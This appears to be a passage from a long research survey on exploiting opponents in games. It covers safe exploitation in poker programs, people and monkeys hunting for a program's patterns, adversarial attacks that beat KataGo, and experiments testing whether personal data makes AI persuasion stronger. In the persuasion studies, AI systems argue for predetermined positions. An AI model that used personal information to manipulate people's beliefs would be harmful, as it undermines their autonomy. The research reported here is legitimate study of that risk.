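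A guarantee based on a poor strategy may be weak. In a version with four bet sizes, a starting strategy that covered only one size had a minimum of −0.297, compared with −0.056 for near-equilibrium play. Jeary and Turrini's algorithms also assume that both players see each other's cards after every hand, which doesn't happen in ordinary poker when someone folds.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar standard for programs that calculate their strategies during play: trying to exploit an opponent should not make the program more exploitable.

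### Testing for a departure from equilibrium

A program can also reduce its risk by leaving equilibrium only when it has good evidence that the opponent has done so. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) proposes playing an equilibrium strategy for a fixed period and then running two statistical tests on the opponent's moves. One compares how often the opponent plays each move with the equilibrium frequencies. The other counts runs of the same move to see whether the opponent repeats moves too often or too rarely. The program exploits the opponent only if at least one test finds a significant difference.

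Ganzfried applied the tests to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. With an overall false-alarm rate of at most about 5%, the tests rejected random play for 195 people, or 39%. Of these, 178 failed the runs test and only 27 failed the frequency test, including 10 who failed both. This fits the earlier evidence that people can play each move about equally often while their sequences remain predictable.

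Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 were playing randomly, but 50 rounds is too few to show that. If someone threw rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, the frequency test would detect it in only about 8% of such matches. The two tests would also miss the imaginary player from the first section whose throws depend on the last result. Against a program that plays uniformly, that player's throws show a pattern only when compared with the program's throws, which the tests don't use.

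The tests do not guarantee a limit on losses either, because an opponent could play badly during the test period to invite exploitation and then switch strategies. Ganzfried proposes the complete procedure but does not measure how much it would win.

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* offers a weaker guarantee that does allow exploitation in rock-paper-scissors. Its method builds a set of strategies that very likely includes the opponent's, then aims to earn more than the value of the game with high probability. The method works only while the opponent's strategy stays within that set.

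### Taking more risk as the evidence grows

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines statistical evidence with restricted responses. Its program starts a match of Leduc hold'em with an approximate equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 types of situation, such as holding a pair and facing a raise. For each action, it calculates a range of plausible frequencies. It treats the action as a mistake only if the whole range is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The ranges account for repeated checking, so the chance of any false alarm during a match is at most 5%, as long as the opponent's strategy is fixed and the grouped counts behave as the method assumes.

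The opponent model then uses the smallest deviation from equilibrium that fits the evidence. For example, if equilibrium play folds 30% of the time in some situation and the plausible range for the opponent is 45% to 75%, the model uses 45%.

At six points in an 800-hand match, the program calculates restricted responses to its latest model. It uses a variant from Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that applies *p* separately at each decision instead of once per hand. The program tries values of *p* from 0 to 0.9 and can move up at most two steps at a time. Before playing a new strategy, it calculates the strategy's exact exploitability and rejects the strategy if this is above a set limit, which was 0.15 chips a hand in the main tests.

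Because the program checks the strategy itself, a mistaken opponent model can reduce its profit but can't push its average loss above the limit. This holds even against an opponent who adapts and knows the program's strategy. The program must play the checked strategy unchanged and be able to calculate the perfect reply to it. The researchers also allow for a small error in their estimate of the game's value. The guarantee is weaker than the one based on gifts, because a limit of 0.15 chips a hand permits an average loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

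The researchers tested the program against 24 artificial opponents. Twelve made one or two serious blunders, such as folding the best possible hand, and otherwise played an equilibrium strategy. The other 12 deviated slightly at every decision. The table gives average gains over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match, in chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
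|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Full exploitation after a profitable trial | 0.034 | 11 | Not checked |

The program gained about six times as much as the method that waited for a profitable trial, but less than a fifth of what a player with perfect knowledge would have earned. Keeping *p* at 0.5 did nearly as well and happened to stay within the limit. Adjusting *p* therefore brought little extra profit on average, and its main benefit was the guarantee. Mixing in a best response on half the hands earned slightly more but was nearly 14 times as exploitable. As in the rock-paper-scissors table, blending equilibrium play with a best response is an inefficient way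 to take risk.

The limit mattered most against deceptive opponents. One such opponent played badly until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. Against it, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while a version without the limit lost an average of 1.25. In tests covering 36,000 hands in three games, the program never exceeded its limit by more than the small allowance for calculation error.

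The program's main weakness was that it often had too little evidence. It confirmed mistakes in only two of the 12 opponents who deviated slightly at every decision. Li and Huang estimate that confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires around 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match provided only 40 to 155 for each type of situation. With a different way of calculating the plausible ranges, the program tried to exploit one of these 12 opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Two of those seven attempts lost slightly, by about 0.002 chips a hand.

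In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks, the program won nothing extra from three opponents whose blunders were worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a perfect player. The blunders occurred in a situation too rare for the program to confirm them within 800 hands. Li and Huang note that their exact safety check is possible only in small games. Extending it to full-size poker would require a reliable upper bound on exploitability.

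### When folded hands stay hidden

Playing more hands does not help a poker program learn about an opponent if the necessary evidence never appears. If the program estimates how often an opponent folds a strong hand using only hands where both players show their cards, its estimate will be zero however long the match lasts, because none of those hands ended in a fold. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) measures how much a program can learn about such decisions while limiting its losses.

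A program can work out what the opponent folded if it sees every hand the opponent continued with. Suppose the opponent is dealt a strong hand half the time and a weak hand the other half. The program bets 100 times, and the opponent calls with 40 strong hands and 10 weak ones. The deal should have produced about 50 of each, so the opponent must have folded about 10 strong hands and 40 weak ones.

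When more betting remains, the program may have to check and call until the end to make sure it sees the cards, and it can lose a lot this way with a poor hand. Guo therefore allows only strategies whose worst average result is at most a set amount below what the original strategy guarantees. The safe observation capacity of a situation is the highest rate at which the program can reach it under that limit, not counting the opponent's part in reaching it.

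For example, suppose the program can safely create a situation in 2% of hands, and the opponent plays into it and continues half the time. Only 1% of hands are informative, so 100 observations take about 10,000 hands. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many hands. A higher risk limit lets the program observe the situation more often, but each further increase helps no more than the one before.

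Guo tested the method in a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of hold'em, using a million simulated hands per match. The opening stake was 1 chip, and the program could risk losing up to 0.5 chips a hand more than its original strategy would in the worst case. It spent a fifth of the hands looking for unusual betting and the rest steering play towards situations where it could see the relevant cards. The table gives gains over the original strategy's guaranteed result, in chips per hand. The certified gain is the smallest gain the program would make against any opponent consistent with its evidence, with 90% confidence.

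| Opponent's mistake | Certified, betting only | Certified, random search | Certified, targeted search | Actual, betting only | Actual, random search | Actual, targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too much in the last round | 0.485 | 0.588 | 0.692 | 0.688 | 0.765 | 0.810 |
| Folds too much in the round before | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.138 | 0.126 |
| Calls badly | 0.232 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.397 | 0.377 |

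Looking for hidden cards increased both certified and actual gains. Targeted search produced the highest certified gains, but random search produced higher actual gains against two of the three opponents. The benefit also depends heavily on the risk limit. When Guo reduced the limit from 0.5 to 0.1 chips, the certified gain from targeted search against the first opponent fell from 0.692 to 0.271.

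Guo also built an opponent whose betting frequencies matched equilibrium exactly but who folded the wrong hands. The program could not certify any gain from betting data alone, however many hands it observed. A version that routinely checked for hidden mistakes detected this opponent in all 30 simulated matches and raised no false alarms in 30 matches against an equilibrium opponent. It certified an average result of 0.655 chips a hand, compared with −0.065 for the original strategy.

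The limit on losses holds however the opponent plays, but the program can learn about the hidden cards only under certain conditions. It must know the probabilities of the deal and be able to bring the relevant hands to a showdown within its risk limit. The opponent must also keep the same strategy while the program collects evidence. Guo's main tests used more than eight times as many hands as the whole Libratus match, which would give a person ample time to change strategy.

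## Whether people can model the program in return

A limit on a program's losses matters only if an opponent can find something to exploit. People can look for patterns in the program's choices while it looks for patterns in theirs. They also have to keep their own choices unpredictable, and someone who is good at finding patterns may be bad at being unpredictable, or the reverse.

### Finding the program's pattern

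In an experiment published in 2024, Brockbank and Vul had 218 people each play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs, which followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The win rates in the table come from *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyses the experiment.

| What the program's next throw depended on | Number of programs | People's win rate |
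|---|---|---|
| Its own last throw, or the person's | 4 | 57.9–66.5% |
| Whether it had just won, lost or tied | 2 | 39.7% and 41.3% |
| The last result and its own last move (up, down or repeat) | 1 | 34.1% |

Random play wins a third of rounds, and a player who knew the rule from the start would win about 90%. People got roughly halfway between those rates against the simplest rules but gained little against the rules based on results. An average of 40% could also come from a minority who worked out the rule and a majority who learned nothing.

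How hard a rule is to find depends partly on how a person describes it. One of the four simple programs copied the person's last throw. The same rule can be described by results: the program moves down after it wins, moves up after it loses and repeats after a tie. A person doesn't have to learn those three parts, because "it copies me" is enough. The two programs that people found hard had no simpler description of this kind.

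The strength of the pattern matters too. In *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* (Dyson, 2021), 36 people played a computer that made one throw in 51% of rounds and split the rest evenly between the other two. Always throwing the counter would have won 51% of the time, but the participants won about 35%. They had just 90 rounds to find each favoured throw, and the pattern was far less reliable than a rule that holds in nine rounds out of ten.

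Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, looked more closely at how people respond to rules based on results. They had 196 people each play 100 rounds against one of two programs, and told them the opponent was a computer algorithm. One program repeated after 80% of its wins and moved up after 80% of its losses. The other moved down after 80% of its wins and repeated after 80% of its losses. Both chose at random after a tie. People finished an average of 4.7 wins ahead of the program that repeated after winning and 19.1 ahead of the one that repeated after losing. A player who knew the rule would have finished an average of about 61 wins ahead of either program.

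When the program tended to repeat after losing, people tended to repeat the throw that had just beaten it, which is the right reply. When the program tended to repeat after winning, people tended to switch throws, but not reliably to the winning one. For example, if a person's rock has just lost to paper and the program is about to throw paper again, the person should switch to scissors, because paper would only tie. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people picked up on the program's repetitions but not on which throw it switched to when it didn't repeat.

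People may have done well against these two programs without modeling them. Many players repeat after a win and change after a loss (win-stay, lose-shift) whoever they face, and that habit happened to work against both programs. But habit can't explain every result. Sundvall and Dyson also tested people against computers that they could exploit only by sometimes breaking this habit, and the participants learned to do it.

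### Thinking of the right rule

A person who loses to a complicated rule may never have thought of it, may have thought of it but failed to confirm it, or may have known it and still picked the wrong throw. Win rates alone can't separate these explanations. To tell them apart, Cross and colleagues used a language-model agent named Hypothetical Minds as a stand-in for a person, since they could change its parts one at a time.

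After each round, the agent writes a guess about the opponent's rule in ordinary language, such as "it plays whatever beats my last throw". It keeps the five best guesses and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to work out what each one predicts for the next round. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The agent then moves the guess's value 30% of the way towards that score, the same kind of update that Veksler and colleagues' program used for attacks.

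Once a guess's value rises above 0.7, the agent stops writing new guesses and acts on that one until its value falls back below the threshold. A guess that is right 85% of the time has an average value of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, so a guess must be fairly accurate to pass the threshold.

Without help, the agent did well and badly against mostly the same programs as people did. It won 74% to 77% of rounds against three of the four simple programs, did modestly better than chance against the two with rules based on results, and did no better than chance against the most complex one. The researchers then gave it various kinds of help, and the table shows the effect against the two programs with rules based on results.

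| Help given to the agent | Win rates |
|---|---|
| None | Modestly above chance |
| An example of a similar rule | 47% and 58% |
| A hint to watch how the opponent moves after each result | 67% and 72% |
| A list of all seven rules to choose from | Nearly as high as with the true rule |
| The true rule | Above 80% |

The agent could recognise the right rule and act on it, but it rarely came up with the rule unaided. Keeping nine guesses instead of one made little difference, and a setting that made the guesses more varied lowered the win rates. With the most complex program, however, the agent struggled even when given the full description of the rule, which took 352 words and included nine separate conditions.

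We can still only guess whether people fail for the same reason. The agent lost to the program that copied its opponent's last throw, though people beat that program easily. A version built on Meta's Llama 3 beat the copying program but did badly against programs whose next throw depended on their own last one. So the resemblance to people depends on which language model the agent uses, and, as with Centaur, similar results don't show that it thinks as people do. GPT-4o is also an old model and a poor guide to what current ones could find. Cross and colleagues suggest giving people the same hints, which would test the idea much more directly.

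Tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, feel and intend, might identify any people who are better than others at working out an opponent. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025) had 433 people complete seven measures related to theory of mind, such as reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A group of 87 played a program that always repeated its move after a win and moved up after a loss. Another 96 played a version that moved up after 80% of losses and down after the rest. The other 250 played each other.

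People scored best against the fully predictable program, but no single measure consistently identified the better players. Only recursive thinking, which means following chains such as "Ann thinks that Bob believes", had a statistically significant link with scores, and only with scores against that program. The researchers made 42 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about two significant ones. A combination of recursive thinking, reading emotions and spatial reasoning predicted scores against the less predictable program and against other people. But over only 20 rounds, scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points even if everyone played at random, which is enough to hide most differences in ability.

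### Hiding a pattern from a program

Some of the most detailed evidence on hiding comes from monkeys. *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game* (Soltani, Lee and Wang, 2006) summarises experiments in which the neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee and his colleagues had three rhesus monkeys play matching pennies against a computer. The monkey looked at one of two targets on a screen and received a drop of fruit juice if the computer had picked the same one. At first the computer chose at random. Later it searched for patterns in the monkey's choices, and then for patterns in choices and rewards together.

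When it used only the monkey's choices, the computer calculated how often the monkey had gone right that day, both overall and after sequences matching its last one, two, three or four choices. It compared each of these five frequencies with 50% using a binomial test, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce a count at least that lopsided. If no frequency differed from 50% at the 5% significance level, the computer chose at random. Otherwise it took the significant frequency furthest from 50%, *p*, and went right with probability 1 − *p*. The version that also used rewards added four frequencies, based on the monkey's choices and rewards in the last one to four rounds.

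Suppose a monkey has gone right 70 times out of 100 after two lefts in a row. The computer then goes right only 30% of the time after two lefts. If the monkey keeps its habit, it gets juice in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of such rounds, compared with 50% if it chose randomly. The computer could cut this to 30% by always going left, which would be the best response.

| Computer's method | Monkey | Went right | Followed win-stay, lose-shift | Got juice |
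|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | C | 70.0% | 66.7% | 49.7% |
| Random | E | 90.2% | 50.8% | 49.9% |
| Random | F | 33.2% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| Used choices | C | 48.9% | 64.6% | 48.9% |
| Used choices | E | 51.1% | 73.1% | 49.1% |
| Used choices | F | 49.0% | 63.3% | 49.5% |
| Used choices and rewards | C | 48.6% | 54.8% | 47.7% |
| Used choices and rewards | E | 49.1% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Used choices and rewards | F | 47.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% |

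When the computer chose at random, habits did not reduce the monkeys' rewards, and each monkey favoured one target. These preferences almost vanished once the computer began to exploit them. All three monkeys kept using win-stay, lose-shift, and used it more and more, because a computer that ignored rewards could not detect it. When the computer began to use rewards as well, the habit weakened but did not quite disappear. By then the monkeys were losing the equivalent of about 0.05 points a round at matching pennies.

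The surviving habit may have helped conceal others. In this game, repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss is the same as copying the computer's last choice. As long as the computer chose at random, a monkey that copied it also produced a random sequence.

*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) reports that each monkey played between 28,344 and 70,111 rounds against each of the two exploiting versions, which gave it a long time to adjust. By the end of play against the version that used only choices, the previous round almost completely determined one monkey's next choice.

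Animals can also learn to exploit the program. The Yale Daily News reports that in another of Lee's experiments, monkeys raised their payoffs over time by countering the computer's strategy. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found the same in rats, which chose between two ports and could earn a reward only when a program failed to predict their choice. Against the weakest program, which resembled Lee's, some rats eventually earned rewards in as many as 60% of trials. Random choices would earn 50%, so these rats must have learned something about how the program made its predictions.

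The strongest program, which combined many weak trends into one prediction, drove the rats towards random play instead. The researchers then secretly changed the game so that one sequence of choices, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. Rats that had previously faced a program of medium strength discovered this within three sessions and earned rewards in about 24% of trials, out of a possible 33%. Rats that had faced the strongest program earned rewards in 14.5% of trials, no more than random choices would. They seem to have protected themselves from the program by ignoring results, and so missed the rewarded sequence.

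### People who have to break their own habits

People in experiments play hundreds of rounds rather than tens of thousands. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) analysed data from 192 students who each played 300 rounds against one of eight programs. Each program kept counts of one pattern known from play between people, predicted the student's most likely next throw and played the throw that beat it.

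| Counts the program kept | What it counted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Repeats, moves up and moves down, relative to the student's last throw or the program's (two programs) | Students beat both |
| 9 | The same moves, separated by the student's last throw, the program's last throw or the last result (three programs) | Students beat the one that used the program's last throw and roughly tied with the others |
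| 27 | Throws or moves after each combination of two earlier events (three programs) | Programs won all three |

On average, the programs finished anywhere from about 50 wins behind to about 50 wins ahead. Of the 47 students who faced the two simplest programs, 39 finished ahead. Of the 46 who faced the two most successful ones, only eight avoided losing. The programs did best with the patterns that are strongest when people play each other.

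A student who became unpredictable would break even on average. To finish ahead, a student had to anticipate the program, so the wins over the simplest programs are evidence that students modelled them. The losses are harder to interpret, because students may have been unable to see the complex patterns in their own throws or to follow how the program used those patterns. Brockbank and Vul suggest a version of the experiment that displays the program's strategy throughout, so that students would not have to remember it.

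A habit hurts a player only if the program is designed to detect it. Dyson also tested 36 people against a computer that countered the mix of their last six throws. If someone had thrown four rocks, one paper and one scissors, it threw four papers, one scissors and one rock over the next six rounds, in random order. People lost 33.4% of rounds, about the same as the 33.9% lost by a separate group against a random opponent. They still changed their throw after 80% of losses, compared with 67% for random players. But this computer only counted throws, so the habit went unpunished, as the monkeys' win-stay, lose-shift habit did.

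People who react less to losing should be harder to predict. In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game* (Parr, Calancie and colleagues, 2022), 54 teenage girls played 600 rounds of matching pennies against a program based on Lee's most demanding version, knowing that it was trying to exploit them. Half had borderline personality disorder, which often involves impulsive behaviour and strong emotions. This group was slightly less likely to switch choices after a loss, and its more impulsive members won more often. These results are tentative, because the groups were small and the researchers call the work largely exploratory.

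Training may help more. Brockbank and Vul describe a 1986 experiment by Neuringer in which people repeatedly saw statistics on how random their sequences were. Eventually, their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's on those statistics. That would protect them against a program that used the same statistics, but not necessarily against one that exploited other patterns.

### A fixed rule is also a pattern

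Dyson points out that if an exploiting opponent follows a static rule, anyone can exploit it in turn. For example, a player who knows the rule of Dyson's own computer can start with six rocks. The computer must then throw six papers, so the player throws six scissors and wins every time. The computer's next six throws must be rocks, which the player beats with six papers, and so on. The player breaks even on average in the first six rounds, then wins all 84 remaining rounds.

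Lee's computer has a similar weakness, though its random choices reduce it. If the monkey that went right 70 times out of 100 after two lefts started going left instead, it would at first get juice 70% of the time, because the computer would still predict that it would go right. The computer's counts cover the whole day, so with these numbers the old habit would remain statistically significant for almost 20 more occurrences of two lefts. Throughout that period, the monkey would be rewarded more than half the time.

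As with the simpler rock-paper-scissors predictors, an opponent who knows the method can run it on the same record and work out what the program will do. The hard part is finding out the method. The programs with 27 counts followed rules as fixed as those with three, and most students lost to them. To predict one of these programs, a student would have to guess which events it was tracking and then keep up to 27 running totals, with ten seconds to choose each throw. A moderately complicated fixed rule can therefore be enough to protect a program against unaided people, even though it is predictable in principle.

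### Finding mistakes in stronger programs

People have more success when they can study a strong program for longer, share what they find or use another program to search for weaknesses. Libratus's professional opponents did some of this when they probed its responses to unusual bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm note that the programs for Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II also trained by forms of self-play. These programs were not modelling individual opponents, so people found mistakes in a general strategy.

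OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Some teams found ways to beat it, but it lost only 42 games, a low rate for a program that anyone could try to break.

AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II program, beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 before losing a live exhibition game to him in January 2019. Komincz repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar made the mistake of pulling its army back to deal with them, and he withdrew and returned, which gave him time to build a stronger force. The version he beat was new and had a more restricted view of the map than the earlier ones, so it may also have been weaker.

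Even a Go program that far outplays any person can have a severe weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones.

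People could learn this attack and carry it out without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, and the attack also worked against other leading Go programs. But people had played such programs for years without finding the weakness. A program discovered it by playing KataGo repeatedly, and people then studied that program's games.

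Defences have only partly helped. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and the use of a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

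## How much a modelling advantage is worth

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent model can add at most the exploitability of the person's strategy to the value of the game, however accurate the model is. For example, someone who shows heads 60% of the time in matching pennies, and has no other habits, would lose an average of 0.20 a round to a program with a perfect model of their mind. A program that only counts heads and tails will soon win nearly as much.

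### What a coin can guarantee

The minimax theorem implies that a person with a randomising device can hold any predictor to the value of the game. In matching pennies, the person tosses a coin before each round and shows the side that lands up. If the program shows heads with probability *q*, the pennies match with probability

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½.

The result is the same for every *q*, so the program averages 0 whatever its model predicts. The person has to keep each toss secret until both players have moved, and has to follow the coin even when it lands heads six times in a row. Only the average is guaranteed, and over 100 rounds the person still has about an 18% chance of finishing at least ten points behind. A person who follows the coin also can't win on average, even against a program with an obvious pattern.

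Poker players can randomise almost as easily. In the earlier bluffing example, the bettor should bluff with a quarter of the worthless hands, which a player could do by bluffing only when a watch's second hand is in the first quarter of the dial. The difficulty is knowing the right probability for every other situation. At one information set a second, a person would need more than nine million years to memorise a strategy for two-player limit hold'em. Memorising one for the simplified version described earlier would take nearly two years without sleep, and the player would still be exploitable in the full game. A poker player therefore has the minimax guarantee in principle but can't use it unaided.

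### Playing with too little randomness

Some players randomise only part of the time. Neyman and Okada (1999), in *Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games*, introduced strategic entropy to measure how random a whole strategy is. It is the largest entropy, in bits, that the sequence of play can have against an opponent who doesn't randomise. A player who tosses a coin in every round of matching pennies has a strategic entropy of one bit per round.

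In *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000), they worked out what a player with a limited supply of randomness can guarantee against an opponent with no limits at all. Let *U*(*γ*) be the most that the player can guarantee in a single round using at most *γ* bits. If the player's limit over *n* rounds, divided by *n*, approaches *γ*, then the best average the player can guarantee approaches

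(cav *U*)(*γ*),

where cav *U* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *U*. In matching pennies, this works out at *γ* − 1 for any *γ* up to 1.

The concave function appears because a player with limited randomness can use a lot of it in some rounds and none in others. The table compares two ways to use the same amount of randomness in matching pennies. A player can choose with the same bias towards one side in every round, or toss a fair coin in some rounds and make a fixed choice in the rest.

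| Random bits per round | Average result, same lean every round | Average result, fair coin in some rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| 0.9 | −0.37 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

The second row includes the player who shows heads 60% of the time. With the same number of random bits, that player could have cut the loss from 0.20 a round to 0.03 by tossing a coin in 97% of the rounds and conceding the other 3%. These are worst cases, which assume that the opponent knows the player's strategy, including which rounds the coin decides. A real program would have to infer this from the player's moves.

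### How much more memory a program needs

A player who can't randomise during a match can still rely on the opponent's limited memory. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, Ben-Porath (1991) asked how much more memory than the opponent a player needs to profit from the difference. Each player uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes a move, and the next state depends on the current one and the opponent's move. The players may pick their machines at random before the match but can't randomise once it starts.

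Suppose a zero-sum game has value *V* when played once. Let *V*(*n*, *m*) be its value when the players repeat it forever, one with a machine of *n* states and the other with *m*. Ben-Porath proved that if the opponent has *Q*(*n*) states, with *Q*(*n*) at least *n*, and

ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* → 0 as *n* → ∞,

then *V*(*n*, *Q*(*n*)) → *V*. Any polynomial satisfies the condition, so even an opponent with *n*¹⁰ states gains almost nothing once *n* is large. An opponent with 2ⁿ states does not satisfy it, because the ratio then stays at about 0.69. A second theorem shows that a sufficiently enormous machine wins completely. It can hold the smaller player to what they would get by announcing every move in advance, which is −1 a round in matching pennies.

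In the proof of the first theorem, the smaller player draws *n* moves at random and repeats them forever. In matching pennies, this could be a list of 100 coin tosses. Anyone who wrote the list down would know it after one pass, but a machine's only memory is its current state. From any given starting state, its guesses about the next 100 tosses have roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being right at least 70 times. More states give it more chances, and by this estimate it needs at least about 13,000 states for an even chance of ever guessing 70% of a pass correctly. Doubling the list to 200 tosses raises that minimum to about 66 million.

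*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) later showed that a machine needs roughly 2ᵏ states to predict nearly every move of a *k*-state player in matching pennies. With 1.9ᵏ states, it still falls short by an amount that doesn't vanish as *k* grows. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) showed that a single machine with about 2ⁿ states, times a polynomial in *n*, can beat every *n*-state machine in all but a finite number of rounds of the same game, and that almost 2ⁿ states are necessary. Ben-Porath's more general method would use about 10²⁵ states against ten-state opponents.

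The theorem offers people little protection against a modern computer in a long match. "Exponentially larger" refers to the number of states, which doubles with each extra bit of memory. The 16 bits in Shannon's penny-matching machine could hold 65,536 different records, and a program needs only about 100 bits to store a cycle of 100 tosses. A gigabyte holds eight billion bits, so a person would need a cycle of billions of moves to outlast it.

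A program can't exploit a cycle in a match too short for the cycle to repeat. A player who tosses a coin 300 times beforehand and plays the results from a hidden list can't be exploited for 300 rounds. If the player then starts the list again, the program can win every round from then on.

### Reasoning one step too far

A player who reasons more deeply doesn't necessarily win either. The table applies the levels of reasoning described at the start to a program that assumes its opponent reasons at a particular level and plays one level higher.

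| Program assumes | Program plays | Player is level 0 (rock) | Player is level 1 (paper) | Player is level 2 (scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Paper | Wins | Ties | Loses |
| Level 1 | Scissors | Loses | Wins | Ties |
| Level 2 | Rock | Ties | Loses | Wins |

Suppose a person throws rock from habit in 50% of rounds, paper after one step of reasoning in 30%, and scissors after two steps in 20%. A program that assumes habit always plays paper and averages 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 points a round. A program that assumes one step of reasoning always plays scissors and averages 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Over 300 rounds, the first program finishes about 90 points ahead and the second about 60 behind. The second program loses because its model overestimates how much the person reasons.

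When there are only two moves, the choice depends on whether the number of reasoning steps is odd or even. *A Paradox in Cognitive Hierarchy Theory*, an article in a student journal, gives the example of a penalty kick. Each further step of reasoning switches the goalkeeper from one side to the other, so a goalkeeper who thinks two steps too far dives the same way as one who stops at the right point. A program needs an accurate estimate of how far its opponent reasons, and it can get one only from the opponent's play.

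### Games in which safety has a price

In matching pennies, a player can guard against prediction by tossing a coin, and gives up nothing that a competent opponent would have let them win. In other kinds of game, protection can mean giving up a great deal. Always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma guarantees a minimum payoff, even against an opponent who predicts it. But a player who always defects loses the gains from cooperation, which are also the source of the profit from extortionate strategies.

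Memory also matters less in the prisoner's dilemma. The results of Neyman and Spencer imply that a player with an exponentially larger machine can act almost as if it saw the other's move first, but in this game that doesn't lower the other player's guaranteed payoff. The players can still compete over how to share the gains from cooperation, and many divisions are possible in equilibrium. With more than two players, as in six-player poker, even an equilibrium strategy may lose.

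Taking advice resembles the prisoner's dilemma more than it resembles matching pennies. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 60% of the time unaided, 80% when following an honest adviser, and 30% when following a self-interested one. Ignoring all advice prevents manipulation and guarantees 60%, but it gives up the 20 points an honest adviser would add. Following the advice raises their expected accuracy only if the adviser is more than 60% likely to be honest.

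### Does knowing the person make AI more persuasive?

If persuasion worked like these games, a program with more information about its listener would persuade better. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this, mostly by giving a language model information about some participants but not others.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. Some versions of the models used people's opinions and the reasons they gave for them, and some also used facts such as age and party. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people took part in short structured debates in which some opponents, human or AI, received six facts about the participant.

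Other experiments dealt with decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used a fictional flood-defence budget on which nobody had a prior opinion. The AI argued against the experts, and for some people it explained its points in terms of their work or hobbies.

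In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals and let them give away a ten-cent bonus. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rate and pupil size while it argued against their opinions, at first without telling them. The table shows how much difference personal information made, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

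| Experiment | People | What the program used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinions, reasons, demographics | 0.43 points more agreement on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic facts | Odds of greater agreement up 49% (−3% to +128%) |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | 658 | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | No significant gain in donations |
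| Caffier and colleagues, second study | 642 | The same | 13.7% of the bonus donated, against 11.1% |
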